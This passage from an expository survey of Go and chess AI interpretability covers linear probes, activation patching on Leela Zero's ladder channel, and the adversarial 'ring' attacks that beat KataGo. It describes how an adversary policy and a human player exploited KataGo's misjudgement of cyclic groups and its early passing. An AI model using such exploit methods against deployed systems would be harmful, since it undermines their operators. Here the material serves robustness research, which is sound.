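A second problem is that removing stones from the middle of a fight may leave a living group without eyes, or a chain in atari in a way that could not have arisen in play. KataGo's network has hardly ever trained on positions like these, so its evaluations of them may be a poor guide to how it evaluates the complete position. The correction for imbalance removes an average error, so it can't fix the problems with individual boards.

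Small errors also grow in the calculation. Calculating an interaction of ten stones requires adding and subtracting 1,024 evaluations, and if their random errors are independent, the error in the total is about 32 times as large as in one evaluation. To absorb this noise, the researchers let the method adjust each evaluation by up to 0.38, which is almost as much as the first stone contributed in the two-stone example.

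The finding that only a few interactions matter also needs some care, because the method looks for the division with the smallest total effect and so favours such a result from the start. Together, the interactions closely reproduce the network's output on all 1,024 boards. But algebra guarantees this for any function, apart from the small adjustments, so it doesn't show that KataGo's network reasons in shapes.

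The professionals who judged the results were co-authors of the paper and had helped to choose the combinations. Zhou and colleagues write that "many" cases fitted and "a few" didn't, but give no count for all 50. A fairer test would mix the chosen combinations with random ones and ask outside professionals to rate them before seeing any values. If their ratings matched the values for the chosen combinations but not for the random ones, the method would probably be finding something that players recognise as shape.

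Even a successful test would explain only the value network's evaluation of a position, not KataGo's choice of move, which also depends on the policy network and the search.

In *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) came closer to explaining individual moves. They asked which existing stones a new stone works with or against, according to the value network of ELF OpenGo. They trained other networks to imitate the value network using only part of the board, then traced the new stone's effect back to the existing stones, giving each one a weight. Go players suggested reasons for the weights, for example that a black stone mattered because it and the new stone split White's stones into two groups.

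Players of 4 dan strength also made their own maps. Their similarity to the program's maps was 0.3633, where 1 means identical. By the usual formula for comparing weights, the two kinds of map shared about 53 percent of their total weight. The players rated the program's maps 3.7 out of 5 on average, between "acceptable" and "good". It's hard to judge the 0.3633 without a simple comparison, such as a map that just highlights the nearest stones. The reasons also came after the maps, so the players were explaining an answer they had already seen.

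### Contact moves and ugly shapes

Players often say that the programs have changed ideas about good shape. A common example is the attachment, or contact move, which places a stone next to an enemy stone. Older advice was to be careful with it, because in the open the attaching stone has only three liberties instead of four, and the opponent's natural replies tend to strengthen the stone it touches. Teachers therefore recommended contact moves more for settling a weak group than for attacking one.

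In *On AI vs human thinking*, jlt writes that attaching to a stone is a good move more often than people had thought, and offers this as an example of new knowledge. This may well be true, but jlt gives no positions or counts to support it. Counting contact moves in the programs' own games would not be enough, because those games may contain more positions that call for such moves than human games do.

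The labelled games of Ikeda and colleagues would allow a better test. Before AlphaGo had played Lee Sedol, the players labelled 441 of the 11,526 moves (3.8 percent) as attachments. A researcher could have KataGo choose a move in each of the same positions and use the naming program to label both the human moves and KataGo's. If KataGo attached noticeably more often, that would support jlt's claim about how often such moves are good. To find out how much people had undervalued attachments, the researcher would also need to compare the score lead after each of KataGo's attachments with that after the human move.

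There is even less evidence that programs have changed how players should judge the shapes they call bad. The combinations that puzzled the professionals in Zhou and colleagues' experiment don't show that any familiar shape, such as the empty triangle, is better than people believed. A program may play an empty triangle only because the usual objection doesn't apply in that position, as in the corner at B1.

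AlphaGo's short version of the 3-3 invasion is a better-documented change. It leaves out textbook moves that would give Black better shape but would also complete White's wall. Players could understand this with their existing idea of good shape, but they had to accept that Black could delay those moves.

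## Whether the networks represent human concepts

To find out whether anything inside a network corresponds to influence, territory or shape, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the board to its outputs. The network computes them in layers, each from the one before, and a single layer can hold thousands of unlabeled numbers.

In the weakest sense, a network represents influence if a person can work out from its activations whether influence matters in the position. This is easy to satisfy because the early layers still contain the positions of the stones, which determine the answer. A stronger sense requires that influence be easier to read from the activations than from the raw board or an untrained network, which suggests that training helped make it readable. In the strongest sense, the network also uses influence to choose moves, so changing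 only the part of the activations that represents influence should change the network's preferred moves as players would expect.

### Linear probes

The usual tool for reading a concept from activations is the linear probe, a simple classifier. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations of one layer, the w's and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ maps any sum to a number between 0 and 1. The researcher fits these numbers on positions where the answer is known and then tests the probe on new positions. If the probe does well, the concept is decodable from that layer. The probe has to be simple, because a more powerful one could learn to calculate influence on its own, and its success would reveal little about the network.

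Researchers often score probes by the ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a random position with the concept than to one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 and 0.4 to two positions with the concept, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three without it. Of the six ways to pair a position with the concept and one without it, the probe gives the higher probability to the position with the concept in five, so its AUC is about 0.83. The measure is useful for rare concepts, where a probe that always answered "no" would usually be right but would have an AUC of only 0.5.

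### Nearly half a million comments

Training a probe for influence requires labelled positions. Tomlin and colleagues took their labels from the reviews in the Go Teaching Ladder, using 9,524 games on the full board with 458,182 comments, typically 14 words long. They recorded which of 30 common Go terms each comment contained, and which of 60 control words, such as "the", "looking" and "hope".

They then fed the positions into two networks. One, which they had trained to imitate the moves in 228,000 games, played at about 1 kyu, a strong amateur level, on an online server. The other was the self-taught ELF OpenGo. For each word, the researchers trained a separate probe on every layer and on the raw board, and they reported the score from the best layer.

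| Word in the comment | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone that approaches a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Moyo (framework) | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Influence | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Thickness | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Wall | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Territory | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Sente | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | 0.62 | 0.64 |
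| Up (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

A pincer is a simple corner pattern that reviewers usually name, while "up" has many everyday meanings. Predictions are fairly good for influence but nearer to chance for territory and shape.

As a group, the Go terms scored clearly higher than the control words. They also scored higher on the imitation network than on an untrained network of the same design, so training had made them easier to read from the network. But the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89 on the two networks, and only pincer, among the Go terms, scored higher on both. Tomlin and colleagues suspect that such words tend to occur alongside certain Go concepts. So a high score like this doesn't by itself show that ELF OpenGo represents a word's meaning, and the same is true of the lower score for "influence".

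The two networks' scores were almost perfectly correlated across the words (0.97). This could mean that a network learns the same concepts from self-play as from other players' moves, or that some words are easier to guess from the board, whichever network processes it.

Tomlin and colleagues also probed the networks for cuts, eyes, ladders and walls, four patterns that a computer can detect by rule. The average AUC for these patterns was 0.96 on the imitation network and 0.98 on ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the words in comments. The probes worked best on the early layers for the patterns and on the later layers for the words. The researchers took this as a sign that the words correspond to more abstract features. The later layers may also work better for words because they take in more of the board, and a reviewer's remark often depends on much of it.

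For influence and sente they had no rules, so they tested only the words.

### What a score of 0.74 can mean

The label behind each score records whether a reviewer used a word, not whether the concept applied. Reviewers often leave out an atari or an eye because both players can see it, and they mention things that never happened in the game. The networks clearly contain the information needed to find eyes, cuts and walls, yet the corresponding words score only 0.64 to 0.74, so most of the shortfall must come from the comments.

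A network could therefore represent influence very well even if the probe's score for it is modest. As an invented example, suppose that influence matters in 2,000 of 10,000 positions, and that reviewers mention it in 10% of those and 1% of the rest. A probe that always recognised influence correctly would get an AUC of only 0.76 against the comments, because most positions where influence matters have no comment about it.

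A probe could also get the same score from a network that represents nothing like influence. Players talk about influence mostly in the opening, when the board is still fairly empty. If 80 percent of the comments about influence and 40 percent of the others came from the first 60 moves, a probe that detected only whether the game had passed move 60 would score 0.70. It could estimate this from the rough number of stones on the board.

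The comparison with an untrained network partly answers this worry, since an untrained network also carries information about the number of stones. However, Tomlin and colleagues report that comparison for the Go terms as a group, so it doesn't show how much of the score for "influence" is due to the stage of the game. An easy further test would be to compare only comments made at about the same move number. If the AUC for "influence" stayed near 0.74, the stage of the game could not explain the score.

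### Formulas instead of comments

Chess concepts have cleaner labels, because programmers long ago wrote formulas for many of them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which also learns by self-play. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. Most of their high-level concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation adds up hand-written terms such as king safety, mobility and threats. They added 116 narrower concepts of their own.

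They trained probes on each of the network's 20 layers at many points during training. For comparison, they also tried to read the concepts from the raw input, and to read random numbers from the activations. Their measure for numerical concepts, r², is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. Once the network had gone through 64,000 of its million training steps, probes on the tenth and later layers could read Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. Many concepts began to emerge at around 32,000 steps, about when the network's opening play changed rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results.

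Some concepts became harder to read in later layers of the network. Probes could read Stockfish's measure of threats, for example, best from an early layer and much less well from later ones. The network may use this information for further calculations and then drop it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probes could never read a few concepts, many of them about pawns.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the paper, also compared games between earlier and later versions of the network. He thought the version after 64,000 training steps differed from the one after 32,000 mainly in its understanding of king safety. His co-authors separately tried to predict the network's estimate of the winner from a few of Stockfish's concepts, and king safety became important to that prediction from 32,000 steps onward. Kramnik formed his view before seeing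 the other results, so this is better support for an expert's reading of games than the AlphaGo Zero paper offered for Go.

The researchers had chosen these concepts in advance, so their probes could miss anything they hadn't thought to look for. To reduce this problem, McGrath and colleagues also broke the activity of each layer into 36 recurring patterns, 720 in all, without using any chess concepts. They could interpret some of these patterns, including one in the third layer that seemed to represent how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most of the patterns in the later layers, which are closest to the choice of move, remained unexplained.

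McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Their example is a queen that can't move without exposing its king to check. Any change to the position that stops the opponent from capturing this queen also changes many other things, including whether the king is in check. A probe for "the queen can be captured" may therefore have learned to detect something that merely occurs alongside it.

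### A concept that the play ignores

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) compared what a network contains with what it does. They used Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling six-sided cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges of the board. Their agent had learned to play on a 9-by-9 board using AlphaZero's method.

In Hex, a "bridge" is two stones that share two empty cells, either of which would connect them. If the opponent takes one, the player takes the other. A dead cell can't affect the result whoever fills it, so a player shouldn't play there. Both concepts are easy to define, and a researcher can generate boards with and without them by computer.

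The researchers built 2,500 boards for each concept and trained probes on them. As a control, they moved every cell to a new place by a fixed scheme, which kept all the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex. They subtracted a probe's accuracy on these scrambled boards from its accuracy on the real ones. They also built 100 test positions for each concept. In a test for the bridge, the opponent took one of the two cells, and the agent won if it answered correctly and lost otherwise.

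By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for bridges and other useful connections. But in 25 percent of the tests for wasted moves, it played moves that could not affect the result. Lovering and colleagues suggest that such moves do the agent no harm when they don't change the winner, much as AlphaGo could play slack moves and still win once it was far ahead. The probes also did worse on these concepts than on bridges, so the agent's network may have encoded them only weakly. Someone who knew only that a probe could detect dead cells would have predicted the agent's play badly.

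During training, the agent's choices began to improve before the probe results did. Its search found the right answers first, and the network learned them later. A program can therefore play in line with a concept before a probe can detect that concept in its network. Even if a probe failed to find influence in a Go network, the program could still use search to find moves that fit the concept.

Lovering and colleagues did not test whether a mistake in representing a concept leads to a mistake in play. Such a test requires changing the network's activations.

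### Changing the activations

*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical study, describes a test on a network that predicts moves in a board game. Researchers added a set of numbers to the network's activations, meant to switch one tile on the board from "yours" to "mine", and compared its predicted moves before and after. If the moves change to fit the altered board, the network was using the information about that tile.

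A network can represent a concept without using that representation to choose its move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports such a case in language models that play a small board game. The researchers found a direction in the middle layers that tracked whose turn it was. Pushing the activations along it left the chosen move unchanged, although random pushes of the same size disrupted the move.

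Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek came closer to testing human concepts in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of chess. They examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero, without its search. They stopped the network's calculation after each layer to see which move ranked highest at that point. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked highest at a middle layer, but another move ranked highest in the final output. Often the winning move was a sacrifice and the move that replaced it was quieter.

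The network looked ahead in these puzzles, even though it chose a different move from the winning one. Probes could still read the later moves of the winning line from its activations, with up to 79 percent accuracy for the third move. This information also affected the output, since removing a single connection that carried it often made the network less likely to choose the winning move.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play had outweighed the calculation. They used Stockfish 8's formulas to measure how much each possible move would improve king safety or reduce the opponent's threats. For each layer, they calculated the change in the activations that would most increase the network's preference for such moves, then shifted the activations in the opposite direction. When they reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at a late layer, the network solved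 92.4 percent of a general set of puzzles, up from 88.6 percent. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. It also solved 71.7 percent of a separate set of 8,648 puzzles in which it had abandoned the winning move, whereas random changes helped much less.

This is the best evidence so far that a human concept can describe something that determines a network's move. But the researchers chose the change by its effect on the output, so it was likely to make the network play less safely whether or not any part of the network measures safety as Stockfish does. They say that the network's internal representation of safety is unknown. Their result resembles Dennett's example of the chess program that brings its queen out early, except that they also found a way to weaken the habit.

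In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) reports an intervention on small Go agents that play on a 7 by 7 board. He sorted each agent's activations into 64 clusters, which he calls concepts, and trained a new policy that received only the number of the current cluster. When he replaced that number with another, the chosen move changed in 69.4 percent of 2,500 trials. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the policy had no other information about the board, so almost any change in its move had to come through the cluster number. The clusters also have no names. Replacing one cluster's moves with random ones cut the agent's wins against GNU Go from 100 to 51.8 percent, so that cluster matters a great deal, but Pravetz doesn't identify it with influence, shape or anything else a player would recognise.

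His test opponent was also weak on such a small board. In one comparison, the method accidentally made the policy prefer the same move in every position, and the policy still won 97.2 percent of its games.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also starts from the network's own features. It extracts them from Leela Chess Zero, links them into chains that lead to a move, and checks the chains by altering particular features. A similar study of a strong Go network might find features that players could name. Apparently nobody has yet altered a representation of influence, territory or shape in such a network and shown that its moves change accordingly.

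### From a readable concept to a reason

A commentator might still cite the probes to support the claim that a program played a move because it builds influence. Written out in full, the argument needs several steps:

1. A probe can predict from the network's activations whether a reviewer will mention influence.
2. The network therefore represents influence itself, and not just something that tends to accompany it.
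3. It uses this representation to calculate its move probabilities or its estimate of the winner.
4. In this position, influence raised the chosen move above its rivals.
5. The search did not choose the move for some other reason.
6. So the program played the move because it builds influence.

Tomlin and colleagues support the opening premise for two networks, neither of which is KataGo. The comments they used can't separate influence from things that usually occur with it, such as an early stage of the game. They don't claim that the networks use the information the probes read, and the language models that ignored the direction for whose turn it was show that a network may not use such information.

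Even if a network used influence in every position, it might rate several candidate moves equally for influence, which would then not explain why it ranked one of them first. The search can also select a different move from the network's first choice, as it did in about a quarter of the middlegame positions that researchers tested with KataGo.

The same argument for representation is stronger when applied to territory, because KataGo's ownership targets supply exact labels and researchers don't have to rely on reviewers' comments. But the claim that the network uses this information to choose a particular move needs the same further evidence.

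An experiment could supply the missing evidence for influence. A researcher would set up many pairs of positions in which the same wall faces an open side in one position and a safe enemy group in the other. The difference in the network's activations, averaged over all the pairs, would give a direction that might represent the wall's influence. The researcher would then shift the activations in the opposite direction in new positions and see whether the network stopped preferring moves that use the wall. For this to count as evidence, random changes of the same size would need to have less effect.

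*The Weight of Silence* (2026), on a chess-playing model, warns that the effect of a single type of intervention may be only a side effect of the disturbance, so the researcher should try several. It would also be hard to change influence alone, because a safe enemy group in front of a wall also affects territory and the safety of nearby stones. A corner sealed off from the rest of the board, like the one where Black lives by playing B1, would be a useful check. Influence has no bearing on the right move there, so if pushing along the same direction made the network stop playing B1, that direction must carry something besides influence.

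## Ladders and life: concepts that programs match only in part

Ladders and life and death are easier to test than influence because they have exact answers. A researcher can set up a position, work out who wins the fight, and check whether the program gets the same result. Nobody can say exactly how much influence a wall has, so a network could track something slightly different without anyone noticing. Positions that rarely occur in games are the most informative, because a program may have learned a rule that works only in familiar positions, while a person who understands ladders can usually judge unfamiliar ones too.

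### Fifty-nine moves at a glance

Suppose White has a stone on D4 of an otherwise empty board, except for black stones on C4, D3 and E3.

1. Black plays D5. The white stone is in atari, so White extends to E4. The chain now has two liberties, at F4 and E5.
2. Black plays F4, which leaves only E5, and White extends there. The chain again has two liberties, at E6 and F5.
3. Black plays E6 and White extends to F5. The fight now looks just as it did after step 1, but one line higher and one line further right.

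If nothing is in the way, this goes on until White reaches T18, next to the top right corner. On the 59th move Black plays T19 and captures 30 stones. But if White already has a stone on Q16, the running chain connects to it and gets three liberties. Black can no longer put the chain in atari with one move, and White can attack the weak stones Black has left along the way. Players call such a stone a ladder breaker.

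The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* reports that human novices quickly learn to extrapolate ladders. Once the pattern has repeated, a beginner can look along the diagonal for a white stone instead of imagining all 59 moves.

### Why ladders came late

The networks in AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero are convolutional, so each step of the calculation combines a point only with the points adjacent to it, including diagonally. A layer of Leela Zero's network takes two such steps, which means information travels at most two lines per layer. The stone on Q16 is 12 lines from D4 and can affect the calculation there after about six layers. Leela Zero has 40, so distance alone doesn't prevent it from judging the ladder.

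Learning how the distant stone affects the ladder is harder. Each playout adds one position to the search tree, so the program needs at least 59 playouts to reach the capture, even if it searches only this line. A network that still plays almost at random gives the search little reason to follow that line. Partly understanding ladders doesn't help much either, because the first 20 moves look the same whether or not the ladder works.

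Silver and colleagues noted that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late. The developers of ELF OpenGo tested it on 100 ladder positions. According to an extract from their paper in *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a thread on a players' forum, the program generally improved during training but still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 playouts per move helped but did not eliminate the mistakes.

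*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes networks that can do better by combining convolution with transformer layers, which can relate distant points directly. To test what the networks had learned, the researchers froze them and trained only a small extra output, much like a linear probe, to predict whether the chased stones escape. The transformer layers raised the share of correct predictions from 59.15 to 80.01 percent. The predictions were still wrong for about one ladder in five, although a beginner can settle the question by following the diagonal.

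### One channel in Leela Zero

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) looked for the part of Leela Zero's network that judges ladders. Leela Zero closely copies AlphaGo Zero's design and receives no information about ladders as input. Du studied the network without the search.

The experiment used 50 pairs of positions in which Black is chasing white stones and has the next move. Only one position in each pair has a ladder breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7 percent without the breaker and 3.4 percent with it. Du calculated these averages from the logarithms of the probabilities. The results show that the network can judge at least these ladders without looking ahead.

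To find out where the judgement comes from, Du ran the network on a board without a breaker but replaced some of its activations with those from the matching board that had one. This method is called activation patching. Du measured the effect as

effect = (L − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

where L is the logarithm of the ladder move's probability after the replacement, L₀ its value without a breaker, and L₁ its value with one. An effect of 0 means that the replaced activations made no difference, and 100 percent means that they account for the whole difference between the boards.

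Each layer has 256 channels, which are maps with one number for every point of the board. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9 percent. Based on the average figures above, this lowers the probability of the ladder move from about 40 percent to about 6 percent. The replacement changes only 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers in the channels of all 40 layers. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7 percent.

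Du changed a small, specific part of the network, and the network's rating of the move changed as a player would expect. This kind of evidence is still missing for influence, territory and shape.

But channel 118 doesn't represent ladders. When Du moved one black stone so that there was no ladder on the board, the network's preferred moves changed completely, while channel 118 stayed almost the same. The channel seems to record whether a white stone lies along a certain path, even when there is no ladder. Other parts of the network must detect the ladder itself, but Du did not find out how.

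The channel also works only for ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Two other researchers found that the other directions each appear to have a similar channel. A person who has understood a ladder in one direction can apply that to the others, but Leela Zero had to learn the four directions separately. Its judgement was also much worse when the ladder had run a shorter or longer distance than in Du's test positions. Du suspects that long ladders are too rare in the training games, because players hardly ever play them out.

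A few channels seemed to track the ladder move by move, but they turned out not to affect the result. The network's evaluation also formed about as early as information from the breaker could arrive. Du concludes that Leela Zero evaluates ladders with simple heuristics rather than an internal search. A beginner who looks along the diagonal also uses a heuristic, but it works in every direction and at any length, and the beginner knows why it works.

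How the network computes channel 118 remains unclear. Du traced it to 154 combinations of layer and channel, but together these reproduced an effect of only 31.5 percent. The experiment used simple breakers, so it is also unclear how the network handles more complicated ones, such as a stone that doesn't stand on the path but allows White to gain a move.

KataGo differs because ordinary code reads ladders and passes the result to the network as an input. If KataGo avoids a ladder that doesn't work, a commentator can point to the input that records this. Showing that the network relied on that input for a particular move would still require an experiment like Du's.

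### Groups that close on themselves

The most striking failures concern life and death. Suppose White builds a group inside an area that Black controls. Black surrounds it, and White then surrounds Black's stones. If the black stones connect all the way round, they form a ring with white stones inside and outside.

A player can often judge such a fight by counting moves. In a simple case, the ring has no eyes and White needs five moves to capture it, while Black needs five moves to capture the white group inside. If it is Black's turn, Black wins by starting the capture immediately. If Black plays elsewhere, White starts first and captures the whole ring. Strong Go programs often treat a ring like this as safe and play elsewhere.

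Wang and colleagues discovered the problem without looking for rings. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how they trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

The adversary first learned to exploit the way the game ends. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory. A human opponent would treat these stones as dead, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Under the computer rules of the match, that area then didn't count for KataGo, and the adversary won. It won 99.9 percent of games this way when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues stopped this by adding a rule, based on Benson's strict definition of safe territory, that kept KataGo from passing too early. They then trained a new adversary against the protected program, which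 learned to attack rings.

Against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which is more than it needs to beat any human, the new adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. With a million visits KataGo still lost 82 percent of 50 games, and with ten million it lost 72 percent. A search of that size takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before White captured the ring.

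The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs. KataGo would beat those amateurs easily, so the adversary's wins against KataGo can't be due to greater overall strength.

People can use the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a strong player, learned it from the adversary's games. According to *Human games*, a page on the team's website, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games on a public server, and Leela Zero, with 4,096 visits per move, in six of nine. He also won after giving a bot nine handicap stones. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose.

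Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share the weakness, although the adversary won only 6.1 and 3.5 percent of its games against them. It had trained only against KataGo, and the other programs replied with moves it failed to predict. Human players have since used ring attacks to beat both programs and the Chinese program FineArt.

### Counting the same eye twice

Wu offered an explanation in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). A convolutional network passes information from each stone to its neighbours, so it may learn to add up eyes and liberties along a group in every direction. This works well if the group has ends, but in a ring the count may go round again and include the same eye or liberty more than once. If the network counts a ring's only eye twice, the group seems to be alive.

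The small ring of stones around a single eye shouldn't cause this problem, since a few layers can take in the whole shape and it appears in almost every game. Large rings are so rare that training puts little pressure on the network to handle them correctly. Wu supports his explanation by pointing out that KataGo solves comparable life-and-death problems when there is no large ring, but consistently fails when there is one.

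Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activations on a position containing a ring with those on a position where a single changed stone broke the ring. A few channels in layer 26 differed sharply, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. A version of KataGo trained on rings differed from the original in much the same channels. These channels seem to be related to the mistake, but the comparisons don't show that they count eyes or that KataGo counts anything twice.

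### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon defended almost perfectly against the original adversary. But when the researchers trained the adversary further, it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer to test whether convolution caused the vulnerability.

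| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games lost to a ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The table can't be used to rank the defences, because each program faced a different adversary and some adversaries trained for longer. For instance, KataGo didn't necessarily get worse between May and December 2023. But every program in the table lost a large share of its games, even when it searched enough to be stronger than most or all human players.

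The programs learned only narrow lessons over the nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had already met, usually in more than 95 percent of games, but the next adversary changed the size of the ring or the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues write that these differences are subtle to people and hardly affect the difficulty of the defence. A player who has learned to count the liberties of one ring can also count those of a larger ring.

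The transformer's result counts against the simplest version of Wu's explanation, in which convolution itself is the cause. A transformer could still learn a similar faulty way of counting from similar games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the common cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself gains little by building positions that neither side can evaluate correctly. Transformer layers may still reduce the problem. In experiments with combined networks, they cut the success rate of a ring attack from 70.44 to 23.91 percent.

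KataGo has other gaps of this kind. In what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, it gives away two stones to capture one back, although the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. The network had the information it needed, since one of its inputs marks the moves that this rule forbids. KataGo lost 91 percent of its games against this attack with 512 visits per move, though more search helped considerably.

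It is uncertain how today's KataGo would handle ring positions. Its strongest networks are now transformers, but KataGo's website gives no results for ring positions, and apparently nobody has published a ring attack on these networks, successful or not. An undated interview with Wu, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. The 2024 transformer was much weaker than the current ones and had no special training on rings, so its 78 percent is a poor guide to how they would do.

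### Alive, or usually alive

When KataGo leaves a group alone, a commentator may say it did so because the group was alive. This is usually accurate in ordinary games, where another move there would be wasted, but it is false in the ring games, because the group was about to die.

The commentator could say instead that KataGo played elsewhere because its network rated the group as safe. This explanation fits both kinds of game and is probably closer to what produced the move. But it describes only the program's estimate, which was wrong in the ring games.

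A network's estimate of whether a group is safe could follow either of two rules. Under the first, a group is safe if it has two separate eyes. Under the second, it is safe if counting eyes along the group reaches two in every direction. The rules agree on every group that doesn't form a ring. If large rings appeared in one of every 10,000 positions, a test of 1,000 random positions would contain none about 90 percent of the time, and a network would then get the same score with either rule.

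Most experiments on what Go networks represent use positions from ordinary games, where a faulty count can give the same answers as the correct rule for whether a group is alive. A probe that found "alive" in KataGo's activations with near-perfect accuracy could therefore have found the faulty count. Researchers can check this by constructing a ring-shaped group and seeing which rule the program follows. They can't do the same for influence, because no one knows the right answer in such unusual positions.

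Tseng and colleagues write that the programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs easily learn. The games show only that the programs don't use such a feature correctly. The differences in layer 26 suggest that KataGo's network does react to whether a ring is closed. It may detect the ring but use that information incorrectly.

### Human mistakes and deeper search

People misjudge positions too. In the first game of his match with KataGo in July 2026, Shin's estimated chance of winning had passed 99 percent when he made a mistake in the lower right corner and lost, according to International Business Times. All professionals blunder sometimes, so one blunder does not show that a player lacks the concept of life and death.

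The comparison fits difficult fights, where both people and programs can miscalculate, better than it fits the rings. KataGo repeats the same mistake against an opponent that amateurs can beat, while a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. Someone who has overlooked a ring can go back, count each of its liberties once, and see what went wrong. KataGo's network needed thousands of further games to correct its judgement of particular rings, and then misjudged others.

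Deeper search protects the programs better. In one of the attacks that followed the nine rounds of training, KataGo lost 81 percent of its games with 512 visits per move but only 4 percent with 4,096. A player who uses KataGo with a long search will therefore see fewer such errors than the network alone would make. In those cases the explanation of the move also changes, because the program found the danger by trying out the capture, not by recognising that the group lacked eyes.

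Search works less well when the capture is many moves away. Each playout ends with the network's estimate, which may treat the ring as safe as long as it is still on the board. The search is then unlikely to explore many moves that would rescue it. The programmer Bram Cohen, in *The weakness of AI Go programs*, argues that the underlying problem is the separation of the search from the network. A person who reads out a local fight and learns that a group is weak can judge the whole board differently from then on. In the programs, the results of the search don't change how the network evaluates the next position.

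Cohen adds that a person can count the moves each side needs without caring about their order. In the race of five moves against five, the player only has to compare the two counts and see whose turn it is. Black moves first and captures on the ninth move of the fight. If each side can fill the other's liberties in any order, there are 14,400 possible sequences. Since 2022, KataGo has used a graph search that can treat a position as the same one when different sequences lead to it, which leaves at most 461 positions.

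## Explanations written by language models

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. Unlike KataGo, it will write reasons for any move on request, in the vocabulary that players use. These reasons may be fluent but false, or they may apply equally well to the move next to it. A language model also has no access to KataGo's computations, so if it recommends the same move as KataGo and cites influence, it is at best explaining its own recommendation.

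### Right moves, vague reasons

*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoGos, a version of the general language model Qwen2.5 that plays Go. LoGos takes a game as a written list of moves and writes an analysis before giving the next move.

For the first stage of training, the researchers took more than ten million positions from game records and had KataGo analyse them. They used a fixed template to turn each analysis into a text that shows whose turn it is, lists several moves with a continuation and a win rate for each, and names the best. They added 100,000 comments by professionals and strong amateurs, along with worked solutions to problems in mathematics and programming.

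In the second stage, LoGos wrote 16 answers for each position, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely. An answer earned 1 for KataGo's top move, 0.8 for the second or third and 0.6 for the fourth to tenth, with small deductions for a wrong win rate or a clearly worse move. Any other move earned 0.1 if the answer had the right format. The explanation didn't affect the reward, so a nonsensical one could still earn full marks if it came with the best move and the correct win rate. Ma and colleagues write that a reward for using Go terms correctly would be hard to add, because no language model yet understands the terms well enough to judge their use.

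The smaller version of LoGos, with 7 billion parameters, chose a correct move in 88.1 percent of 1,000 test positions. The test is lenient, since any candidate that KataGo listed counts as correct, apparently up to ten per position. A version of KataGo that imitates 18-kyu beginners scored 67.4 percent, and one that imitates top players scored 87.8 percent.

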